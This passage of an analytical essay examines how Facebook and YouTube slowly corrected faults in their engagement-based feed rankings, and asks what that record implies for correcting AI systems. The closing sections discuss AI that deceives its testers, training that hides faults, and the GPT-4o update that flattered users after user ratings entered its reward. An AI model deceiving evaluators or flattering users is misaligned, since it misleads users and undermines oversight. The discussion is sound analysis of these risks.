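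Optimists can fairly point out that outsiders, with no access to the platforms' data and little chance to tune their formulas, found a repair that barely reduced time spent. A company that runs hundreds of experiments could probably do better. Sceptics can ask why the companies hadn't done so. Facebook had rejected or weakened stronger repairs when they reduced MSI or visits, and this experiment suggests that it might have found milder ones that barely affected either. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it measured time and not visits, the figure Facebook had been protecting in 2020.

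Only 3,739 of the participants answered the final survey, and the sample leaned Democratic and was well educated. The researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, which supports the comparison between groups but doesn't show that the results apply to everyone else.

### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

The most awkward result for people trying to fix feeds comes from *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026). Three of its four researchers also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Their extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a classifier predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The six-week experiment ran twice, during the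 2024 campaign and in mid-2025. The main analysis covers 664 people.

Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among people for whom the extension hid toxic posts, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. To check whether gaps in the feed caused the increase, the researchers had the extension hide a similar number of posts at random for part of the control group. This had no effect on mental health.

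Loneliness seems to be the main reason. It rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances. Heavy users of Facebook and X were affected, but heavy users of Reddit, which is organized around topics, hardly were. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear allegiance came from the user's own side. By hiding rude posts from friends, the extension kept users from seeing what their friends were arguing about.

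There are reasons to treat the finding cautiously. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, fewer than half reached the main analysis, though the dropout rate was similar across groups. The researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first round's main survey, so fewer people answered them. The 12-point rise also looks too large for the average effect. If symptom scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations moves at most about 6% of people across any cutoff. Either the harm fell mainly on people already near the cutoff or the figure is partly due to chance. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which had many more participants, found no change in well-being, though it moved toxic posts down instead of hiding them and asked different questions.

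Even if the true effect is half as large, the experiment shows how a correction can have its own proxy failure. The toxicity score stands in for harm to the reader. A platform that counted the toxic posts people saw would judge the filter a success. So would one that relied on what users noticed, because people with filtered feeds were no more likely than others to report a change. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found the problem because they asked clinical questions. Because hate speech online has been linked to violence against minorities, they don't conclude that platforms should leave toxic posts alone. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, or moderating posts by acquaintances more lightly than those by influencers.

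### Experiments that changed the feed but not the people

Experiments on X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge produced small gains, but several larger changes to feeds did not change political attitudes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not change. The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures centres on this experiment.

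A chronological feed is a poor test of whether a better ranking formula would help, because it removes the quality signals along with the engagement predictions. The abstract of *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that people saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram. The effects of these changes could have cancelled out. Stanford University's account of the X experiment describes such interventions as blunt instruments. But other studies with Meta changed the feed more selectively, by removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, and Stray and colleagues report that these changes had no effect on polarisation either.

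In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) spent several months reducing how much people saw in their feeds from pages, groups and websites that repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure fell by about 70% on both platforms, with no measurable effect on the attitudes and beliefs the researchers had planned to test.

Most people's feeds contained little from untrustworthy sources to remove. If 2% of someone's feed came from such sources (an invented figure), a 70% cut would change 14 posts in every thousand, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted more than a hundred in every thousand. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who had previously seen a lot of untrustworthy content didn't change either. Perhaps beliefs formed over years don't fade within months, or perhaps many of those people sought out such sources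 because they already agreed with them.

Optimists can take some comfort from these results. If the faults in Facebook's feed had little effect on people's attitudes, years of slow correction did less damage than critics feared. The results also support Facebook's denial that its formula caused the world's divisions.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a less comfortable explanation, which is that removing an algorithm may not undo the effects it has already had. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on separately from those of switching it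 off.

Switching on the algorithmic feed moved political opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, and engagement rose by 0.14. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect on their opinions.

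The researchers trace the asymmetry to whom people follow. X's formula promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organisations, and people who saw the posts it promoted began to follow conservative activists. When they returned to a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, they still saw the activists. YouTube's demotion of borderline videos left a similar gap because it did not apply to subscribers.

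A shift to the right isn't in itself a proxy failure, and people may be glad to have found the new accounts. But the same mechanism would also preserve a harmful change. This is a serious problem for fixing proxy failures by iteration, because a company could notice a fault, fully correct its formula and still leave users with the follows and opinions they got from the old one.

The 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed had chosen an unusual setting, so the algorithm might affect other new users differently. Neither switch affected partisanship or dislike of the other party. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

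### Why publishers never noticed

Like Facebook's own holdouts, these experiments changed what users saw but gave publishers no reason to change what they wrote. Suppose a newspaper's Facebook page reaches 500,000 people, 50 of whom are in an experiment. If the new ranking doubles the reach of the paper's calmest articles among those 50, the page's total reach grows by at most 0.01%. The editor doesn't notice and keeps writing for the formula that ranks posts for the other 499,950 readers.

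That removes one of the main ways engagement ranking is supposed to do harm. For instance, once the Polish party had turned negative, its followers would have seen its attacks in a chronological feed too. Milli and colleagues make this point about the null results from Meta and about their own chronological list, which drew on tweets by people who had learned what Twitter rewarded. So neither the disappointing experiments nor the encouraging ones can show how much a platform would change its users' attitudes by correcting its formula for everyone.

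Stray and colleagues expect the benefits would be larger, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively and people who are less polarised tend to share less polarising material. This is plausible, since the incentive that pushed the Polish party towards attacks could work in reverse.

However, publishers would also look for weaknesses in the new formula. The researchers had planned to reward "nuance" in two of their five rankers, but dropped it when they found that the classifier mostly picked up the length of comments. The length test in Facebook's 2018 points system had the same weakness. On a live platform, publishers would have had an incentive to find that flaw and pad their posts. Writers could also learn to phrase attacks in compassionate language. In a six-month experiment that no publisher knows about, no one tries to game the formula, so it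 will look harder to game than it is.

Measuring how publishers react would require changing the formula for nearly everyone in some countries or language groups and leaving it alone in others. Only the platform can do that, since an extension on a few thousand desktops reaches too few users. Some of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommendation system for Bluesky and related apps, where users can choose among feeds made by different people. Writers there will have a reason to adapt only if a large part of their audience chooses the new feeds.

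## What the corrections have in common and where they differ

Company staff or surveys detected nearly every fault that Facebook and YouTube later corrected. Changing the formula then took between five months and nearly four years. The table compares twelve corrections, starting with those whose delay is known, from shortest to longest. The delay is the time from the first good evidence inside the company until the change reached most users.

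| Correction | Who noticed | What prompted action | Delay | Effect and cost | Durability and gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook relies less on MSI in 11 countries (2018) | Facebook, from falling app use in India | Loss of daily users | About 5 months | Not public | Not public |
| YouTube moves from clicks to watch time (2012) | YouTube engineers | Goodrow's campaign; longer viewing also meant more revenue | 6 months from his email | Views down 20%, visitor numbers steady | Lasted, with surveys added; creators padded videos |
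| "Angry" emoji loses its points (2018–2020) | Facebook staff | Internal research | A year or more | Less misinformation and violence, activity unchanged | Weight still zero when last reported, in 2020 |
| No reshare bonus for civic and health posts (2020) | Facebook data scientists | Internal proposals | About a year | Less false content in early tests; Zuckerberg refused a general version | Current status not public |
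| YouTube demotes trashy videos (2015–2017) | YouTube, helped by viewers' reports | Unpleasant homepages, perhaps an advertiser boycott | One or two years (accounts differ) | Watch time down 0.5%, later up 0.5% | Still in use in 2019 |
| YouTube demotes borderline videos (2019) | An employee by 2016, later researchers and the press | Probably press, politicians and advertisers | At least 2 years, and 2 more to reach every market | US watch time from non-subscribed recommendations down 70%, by YouTube's count | Partial rebound by early 2020 |
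| Facebook gives comments and shares less weight on political posts (2021–2022) | Facebook data scientists, publishers, parties | User surveys, and criticism after the Capitol attack | 3 years 8 months | Reactions to news down by up to 78% | Meta reversed the policy in 2025; weights not public |
| Facebook demotes clickbait and ad farms (2014–2017) | Facebook | Unclear | Unknown; Bengali followed over 2 years after the 2016 filter | Users without these and other quality terms were less active after 2 years | Spammers turned to fake play buttons |
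| Facebook adopts MSI (2018) | Facebook staff | Falling comments and original posts, worry about passive use | Unknown | More daily users, no measured gain in well-being | Some publishers and parties became more hostile |
| Facebook's election measures (2020) | Facebook staff | The election, then the Capitol attack | Prepared in advance | Untrustworthy share of news views about 24% lower, with no control group | Mostly withdrawn within months |
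| Facebook demotes posts "bad for the world" (2020) | Users, in Facebook's surveys | Internal research | Unknown | Strong version reduced visits, so Facebook chose a weaker one | Not public |
| Meta adds an interest survey to Reels (by 2026) | Viewers, in Meta's surveys | Poor guesses about interests | Unknown | High ratings up 5.4%, engagement up 5.2% | Too new to judge |

The companies could expect the two quickest corrections to increase use or viewing. The two slowest dealt with conspiracy videos and hostile political posts, which could keep people active. Seven dated cases are too few to prove that companies correct rankings faster when the change is likely to increase engagement, but the reasons for the delays also suggest this.

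### Why faults lasted

A fault can last because nobody has seen it, because nobody knows how to fix it, or because the people in charge won't accept the tradeoffs of fixing it. Better testing helps with faults nobody has seen, but it doesn't help when managers have already refused a repair.

Facebook's slowest repair is documented well enough to divide into stages. The company launched MSI in January 2018, and 54 months passed before the lower weight on comments and shares for political posts reached all users in July 2022.

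| Period | Months | What held up the repair |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 2018 | 10 | Staff were still gathering evidence |
| November 2018 to April 2019 | 5 | Unknown |
| April 2019 to April 2020 | 12 | Staff proposed and tested limits on reshares; the managers' part is unclear |
| April 2020 to August 2021 | 16 | Probably Zuckerberg's condition that repairs must not materially reduce MSI |
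| August 2021 to July 2022 | 11 | Tests and a gradual launch |

Facebook's ignorance therefore explains at most 10 of the 54 months, and probably fewer, since users were already telling the company in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse. The 16 months are an inference. Zuckerberg set his condition for reshares of all kinds of post, and by then Facebook had already removed the reshare bonus from political posts. But a lower weight on comments would also tend to reduce MSI, so the same objection would apply. No public document shows that anyone proposed this particular change to him in 2020.

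Ignorance mattered more in the clickbait cases. YouTube's views were surging before 2012, so the number everyone watched showed no problem, and a different measure revealed the fault. Later, short experiments did not show the benefit of demoting trashy videos, but a longer test showed that the change was worth keeping.

One way to judge whether a company was unable to fix a fault is to check whether the eventual repair used a tool it already had. Facebook set the weights on the "angry" emoji and on comments itself and could have lowered them on any day, so inability can't explain those delays. YouTube's demotion of borderline videos is harder to judge because the company had to recruit evaluators and train models, and it made more than 30 changes in 2019 alone. But it had been developing a classifier for trashy videos since 2015, and it had turned down a similar remedy from an employee who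 left in 2016. Technical difficulty explains the slow progress after January 2019 better than it explains the late start.

A company may also be unable to fix a fault because it has not spent money on it. Facebook's clickbait filter needed labeled examples in each language, and the company could have paid people to label them sooner. Where its civic classifier worked badly, Facebook could have removed the reshare bonus from every post, as its staff proposed.

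The clearest refusals to give up engagement are Zuckerberg's answer on reshares and the weaker demotion of posts that were "bad for the world". There is no public estimate of the long-run loss in either case. When Facebook stopped counting "angry" reactions, the feared loss turned out to be zero. Some of what looks like greed may be caution about a loss that nobody had measured properly.

The evidence is too thin to explain several other delays. Employees attributed YouTube's slow action on troubling videos and the end of Facebook's election measures to a fear of losing engagement or growth, but outsiders can't easily check those claims. Accounts of the trashy video classifier contradict each other. For clickbait on Facebook, the "bad for the world" posts and the Reels survey, no public record shows when staff first knew of the fault.

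### How well the two readings fit

The optimistic reading is right that the companies could find faults. In all twelve cases, insiders raised the problem or surveys revealed it, and for MSI this took less than a year. Several repairs, such as cutting the weight on "angry" reactions, had measurable effects, and Meta withdrew its harshest limits on political content when they went badly.

But the table leaves out any fault that nobody noticed. The twelve cases show that staff can find faults without outside help, but not how many they missed.

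The sceptical reading better fits what happened after staff found the faults. Facebook judged the reshare repair by the same metric the repair was meant to fix, weakened a demotion that worked, and withdrew most of the known election measures within months. Publishers or creators adapted to the watch-time, clickbait and MSI formulas, and perhaps to YouTube's demotion of borderline content.

Outside pressure played a clear part in three of the twelve corrections (borderline videos, political posts and the election measures) and may have played one in the trashy video case, so sceptics go too far if they claim that it explains most of them. They also have trouble explaining the "angry" emoji correction, which should not have taken a year or more if Facebook quickly made every repair that lost it nothing. Ordinary inertia and uncertainty about what Facebook would lose seem to have been enough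 to delay the correction.

The limits on political content complicate both sides' arguments. Facebook kept the reduced weights for about two and a half years after the global launch, though publishers lost much of their audience there and an internal assessment of the harsher version had found large drawbacks. So the company was willing to accept some drawbacks. But the limits were also partly a way to escape accusations of bias, and Facebook changed the policy when the political climate changed.

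A correction's effect on engagement metrics predicts its outcome better than who noticed the fault. YouTube's watch-time ranking and its trashy video classifier increased viewing, and both lasted. Facebook refused a repair that threatened MSI and diluted one that reduced visits. A team can defend a repair more easily when the benefit appears in a number its managers already follow. A team trying to prevent harm that doesn't drive users away has to justify a measured loss.

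### What leaks and company posts leave out

Most of this evidence comes from people with a reason to publish it. Companies write about corrections that went well, employees leak documents when they are angry, and journalists choose the most troubling ones.

Suppose a company made 100 corrections, 80 without trouble and 20 after a fight between staff and managers. If the public learns of ten from each group, half of the known corrections will have followed a fight, compared with a fifth of all corrections. If most of what the public learns comes from the company's own posts, and it hears of 16 smooth corrections and one that followed a fight, the share will be 6%. The same history can make fights look common or rare, and outsiders don't know how many corrections of each kind they are missing.

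Comparing the companies is also risky because the evidence about them is uneven. Much of the evidence on YouTube comes from Goodrow and the company's own posts, while critical accounts come from interviews with former employees. For Facebook, researchers have a large leaked archive of memos and staff arguments. No archive of that size has leaked from YouTube, which may be partly why it looks calmer and more successful at correcting its ranking. The Facebook memos are also most detailed for 2018 to 2020, so the public knows much more about how the company broke its formula than about how it has managed it since.

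Some evidence is still useful despite the bias. A selective leak can't create an event that didn't happen, so Zuckerberg's reshare decision is good evidence that concern for engagement can block a repair, but poor evidence of how often it does. Facts that run against a source's interest are also more convincing. The files that embarrassed Facebook also show that cutting the "angry" weight didn't reduce activity, and Goodrow's post reports that demoting trashy videos lowered watch time at first. Measurements by outsiders, such as the daily collection of YouTube's recommendations, don't depend on which internal results are released, though outsiders can study only what they can see.

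Lawsuits have added more documents. According to the privacy group EPIC, the American states that sued Meta over harm to teenagers relied heavily on its internal research and communications, which they got through discovery, the process by which each side must hand over relevant documents. Lawyers also pick the most damaging documents, but their opponents can respond with others, which doesn't happen with a leak. Meta had little time to do so in this case, because the trial began on 18 August 2026 and the two sides settled eight days later, the day after Mosseri testified.

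### Laws and lawsuits that bear on ranking

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest platforms explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. They must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create. The alternative version gives Europeans a choice but doesn't change the default formula. The duty to reduce risks could require changes to that formula, and the European Commission, which enforces the law, has begun to use it that way.

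The European Commission opened its investigation of Meta in May 2024, a few months after one of TikTok. Its first findings on addictive design, in February 2026, concerned TikTok. The Commission said TikTok should phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. The possible fine is up to 6% of worldwide turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that TikTok's parent company reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram, objecting to features including personalised recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

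The European Commission made its most specific demands about ranking on 6 November 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects to "rabbit holes", meaning endless, repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. According to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, regulators want TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos. They consider TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

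Dropping viewing time from TikTok's ranking would reverse the kind of change YouTube made in 2012. Suppose a viewer lingers for 40 seconds on a video about loneliness and taps nothing, then watches 15 seconds of a pottery video and asks for more like it. Ranking by viewing time would favour the loneliness video, while ranking by stated preferences would favour the pottery video. Like Meta's interest survey, this remedy would miss some harm, because some people ask for more of what harms them.

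So far these proceedings have not forced a change in any formula. All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can answer them before the Commission decides. In September a spokesperson said the Commission had "nothing satisfactory on the table" to close the case, according to Eunews (2026). Fifty-two members of the European Parliament had just complained that American courts were moving faster, and the spokesperson replied that the American case had lasted three years, while the Commission had reached the same preliminary conclusions in two. At two or three years, outside enforcement has been about as slow as Facebook's slower internal repairs.

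American states have used both legislation and lawsuits. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. New York's could not take effect until the state's attorney general had written rules, and a technology trade group challenged California's in court. Neither law sets the weights inside a feed, and there is no clear public evidence that either has changed a ranking formula.

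The lawsuits have changed slightly more. On 26 August 2026 Meta settled, without admitting wrongdoing, with 48 states that accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., hidden like counts and the option of a feed that isn't personalised. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

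In December, Instagram began offering American teenagers the new feed, which shows only accounts they follow, newest posts first. According to Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026), Meta must offer the choice within ten days of detecting a new teen account and repeat it every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It can't preselect the answer. Parents who supervise an account can make this feed the default, and the teenager then needs their approval to switch back. Infobae also reports, citing Kentucky's attorney general, that a court had earlier refused to order a chronological feed, so the states obtained it through negotiation.

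Teenagers still get a feed ranked by Meta's formula unless they or their parents choose the new one. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, told The Korea Times (*Time limits, midnight cutoff*, 2026) that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He compared the daily limit to rationing alcohol or cigarettes, which are just as bad for you when rationed, and wanted Meta to address what it recommends.

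There is a case against making the simpler feed universal. Mosseri said in 2024 that Instagram had tested this feed as a default several times, and that people used the app less and less and reported being less satisfied with it. Engadget's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* also reports his claim that their friends received fewer likes and messages and used Instagram less. He published no data, and he runs a business that depends on use, but the fall in use fits the results of the 2020 election experiment with chronological feeds. The new option won't show whether satisfaction falls too, because teenagers who choose it will differ from those who don't.

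The time limit could affect ranking indirectly once it takes effect in 2027. A teenager who would otherwise scroll for three hours will stop at two whichever videos Instagram shows her, so Instagram gains nothing from a formula that would have kept her there longer. It still gains from lengthening the sessions of someone who uses the app for 50 minutes a day, so the limit weakens the incentive only for the heaviest users, though they worried the states most.

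Individual lawsuits have made it more expensive for the companies to do nothing. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Thousands of similar cases are pending. If 3,000 of them ended with the same award, the total would be $18 billion, about as much as Meta agreed to pay the states. So far the companies have settled many of the leading cases. These settlements compensate the people who sued but have not required any announced change to the ranking formula. The Pulse of NH's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case* (2026) reports that in a separate case a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change its apps, and that Meta said it would appeal.

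The settlement with the states also addresses one reason a company might refuse a costly repair: its users could move to a rival that hasn't made it. If other large platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. EPIC reports that roughly 30% of the settlement money, or about $5 billion, also depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments. Meta has asked both companies to join, but neither had agreed by early December 2026.

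## What the record implies for correcting other AI systems

Many people who follow the history of feeds mainly want to know whether developers could correct chatbots, and the more capable systems that may come after them, in the same way. Some cite feeds as evidence when they argue that a developer can stay in control of a system by watching it in use and continuing to fix it. Others cite feeds because they expect this method to fail in the cases that matter most.

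### Why optimists expect faults to appear in time

The fullest recent defence of iteration is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They argue that organisations don't give a system power over important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI that only pretends to behave well is a harder case, but they call deception "a mere engineering problem". They say developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to look for deception and put more safeguards around the system.

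Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from transport. Waymo, which they describe as the most cautious of four self-driving car companies, leads on safety and has done well commercially. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think the safety records caused much of the difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat social media as a case that went differently from car safety. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations, market forces were arguably too weak to align revenue with the public good, and regulators acted slowly. People can easily blame a crash on a car, but researchers still dispute what feeds do to their users. Carmakers have also had a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades nobody held them responsible for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to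 resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The slow corrections at Facebook and YouTube are therefore compatible with their argument, but don't show how many AI products will be like feeds.

The paperclip example may also make testing look easier than it is, because anyone can see that a robot shouldn't steal. Facebook's MSI formula passed its early tests because comments held up and more people visited each day. A system has to fail a test before anyone redesigns it, and it won't fail if the test uses the same proxy as the system. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. Ranking by watch time had a narrow objective and was very effective commercially, though a feed is much simpler than the agents they have in mind.

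In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. They add that they should have been clearer that this also applies to diffuse risks, such as those people attribute to feeds. Critics doubt that the comparison with older technologies holds. A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true.

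### Why sceptics expect iteration to fail

John Wentworth, who writes about AI safety, accepts that people in most fields succeed by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that humanity will probably survive if this works for AI, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. Two widely discussed cases are a sudden jump in a system's abilities, which would mean the first version has to be right, and a system that behaves well during testing to deceive its testers. Wentworth thinks simpler failures are at least as likely, and the history of feeds contains partial examples of most of them.

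Training can hide a problem without fixing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and the customers' problems continue. YouTube's figures on borderline videos may have a similar weakness, since they could improve if creators evade the models that detect these videos.

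Wentworth mainly criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI to give answers that people judge favourably. If the judges consistently overlook some kind of mistake, training won't remove it and may encourage it, so the remaining faults will be the ones people find hardest to see. But RLHF also removes faults that people do see, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit this kind of training with reducing harmful and biased answers. The balance between fixing faults and hiding them probably varies from one fault to another.

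People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody asks whether it could be turned into a bomb. Meta's question about whether a reel matches someone's interests has a milder version of this problem, since a person with an eating disorder can truthfully say yes to a diet video. Other harms take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the damage. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, though, so ignorance was not the only reason petrol companies kept using it. Feeds might also do slow harm through many ranking changes whose separate effects are too small to detect.

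*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) applies the same concern to society as a whole. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects machine learning to help people much more with goals they can easily measure, such as persuading a voter, than with goals they can't, such as helping the voter decide well. He predicts that people will cope with the resulting problems for a while by "recognizing them, improving the proxies, and imposing ad-hoc restrictions". Eventually, he expects the systems to become too complex for people to work out the corrections directly. People will then need trial and error to choose corrections, and that process will also pursue something easy to measure.

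Christiano's description of the early period closely matches what Facebook and YouTube have done since 2012, so successful corrections to feeds are not evidence against him. Signs that the corrections themselves were starting to serve a proxy would be evidence for him. One clear example is that Zuckerberg would not approve a wider repair to reshares if it materially lowered MSI, the metric the repair was supposed to fix. But he made that decision himself, and the problem was simple enough for his staff to explain in a memo. That is far from the "slow-rolling catastrophe" Christiano describes, in which people can no longer tell what has gone wrong.

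When a failure would be irreversible, developers have to fix its cause before it happens, so the speed of correction determines how many attempts they get. Suppose a developer has three years to fix a fault before it could cause a disaster. If each correction takes five months, as Facebook's quickest dated repair did, the developer has time for seven attempts. Facebook's repair to political posts took three years and eight months, and at that speed the developer wouldn't finish the first attempt. Facebook had no such deadline, so although delay meant more angry posts and perhaps some lasting damage, the company could keep trying.

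### Two lessons from the same feeds

Writers on AI have used feeds both as a warning and as a reason for hope. The warning is more familiar, as in Russell's *Human Compatible*. Jonathan Stray, who later led the six-month experiment with alternative rankings, made a similar point in April 2020. His *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, from the Partnership on AI, uses a social media product optimised for engagement as an example of how the wrong metric can do harm.

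Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, described two cases in which a large platform appeared to have improved its objective. Facebook adopted "well-being" metrics in 2017, and YouTube began using measures of user satisfaction around 2015. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, in *What are you optimizing for?*, reviewed similar changes for diversity, fairness and accuracy, in most of which the company trained a classifier on examples labelled by people. They concluded that this approach had worked in practice for a variety of issues, but that companies dealt with problems one at a time and seldom involved users.

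The Facebook case looks worse now than it did when Stray published his paper in November 2020. Facebook's 2017 metrics were presumably the ones that became MSI. Stray couldn't have known that Facebook's own survey of 100,000 people had found no gain in well-being, because the Wall Street Journal didn't report on the leaked documents until ten months later. The public may have the same difficulty judging corrections by other AI companies, because a company can announce a better objective years before outsiders learn whether it helped.

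### Are feeds an easy case or a hard one?

Feeds are in some ways easier to correct than other AI systems. Facebook's engineers could find the weight on the "angry" reaction and set it to zero. Platforms can also reverse a change almost at once and measure its effects by comparing users who got it with a holdout group who didn't. A language model has no single number for flattery or dishonesty, because training spreads these behaviors over a huge number of parameters. Its developers can change what they reward and train it again, but this is slower and can affect other abilities.

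A ranking formula also works the same way in an experiment as in normal use. Engineers can be wrong about what an experiment measures, but not because the formula deceives them. Developers of more advanced systems may not be able to count on this because, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

The worst delays at Facebook had little to do with technical difficulty. Staff already had a repair, but managers were reluctant to accept its drawbacks. The fact that companies took up to four years to correct faults this easy therefore doesn't quite show that they will take longer with difficult ones. The record on feeds is better evidence of companies' willingness to fix a fault than of their skill. A company might be willing to fix a more complicated system and still not know how.

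Feeds may also be an unusually bad case, because the companies profited from the faults. Advertisers pay for Facebook, so a formula could annoy users and still bring in money for years. A law firm that pays for an AI assistant will probably cancel if the assistant invents court cases, so the developer has a strong reason to correct the fault, as YouTube did with clickbait. People also disagree about how much politics a feed should show, and Meta has changed its policy in both directions, whereas people agree that fewer car crashes are better. Spammers also constantly look for weaknesses in a feed, which is less of a problem for software that reads hospital X-rays.

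Paying customers help correct a fault only if they can recognise it and dislike it. Flattery is a difficult case because many people enjoy it, at least in small doses, and may not recognise it as a fault.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The case closely parallels engagement ranking because OpenAI had added users' ratings to the model's training objective.

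OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

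A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is

R = m + w · a

where m is the main signal's score, a is the chance of a thumbs-up and w is the weight on users' ratings. An honest answer to someone with a bad business idea scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance. The honest answer earns more reward as long as w is below 1, and above that the flattering answer does.

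The arithmetic is the same as in a feed, but its effect is harder to undo. A feed ranks posts that people have already written, so cutting a weight changes the order immediately. Training changes what the model tends to write, so setting w to zero afterwards would affect only future training, and the model would keep writing that way until OpenAI retrained or replaced it.

OpenAI had some warning. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In a trial on a small share of users, people preferred the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. But the team responsible for the chatbot's tone said that HH felt off, and staff opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy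 in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and finished releasing HH on 25 April.

Users complained right away. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

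OpenAI therefore corrected the fault about four days after HH reached everyone, much faster than Facebook or YouTube made any of their dated corrections. It also gave up a version that had increased daily use. Facebook had refused to give up use in 2020, when it weakened the demotion of posts that were "bad for the world". Optimists can fairly claim OpenAI's correction as a success. It helped that the fault was obvious enough for users to post examples and laugh at them, and that OpenAI had an older version ready.

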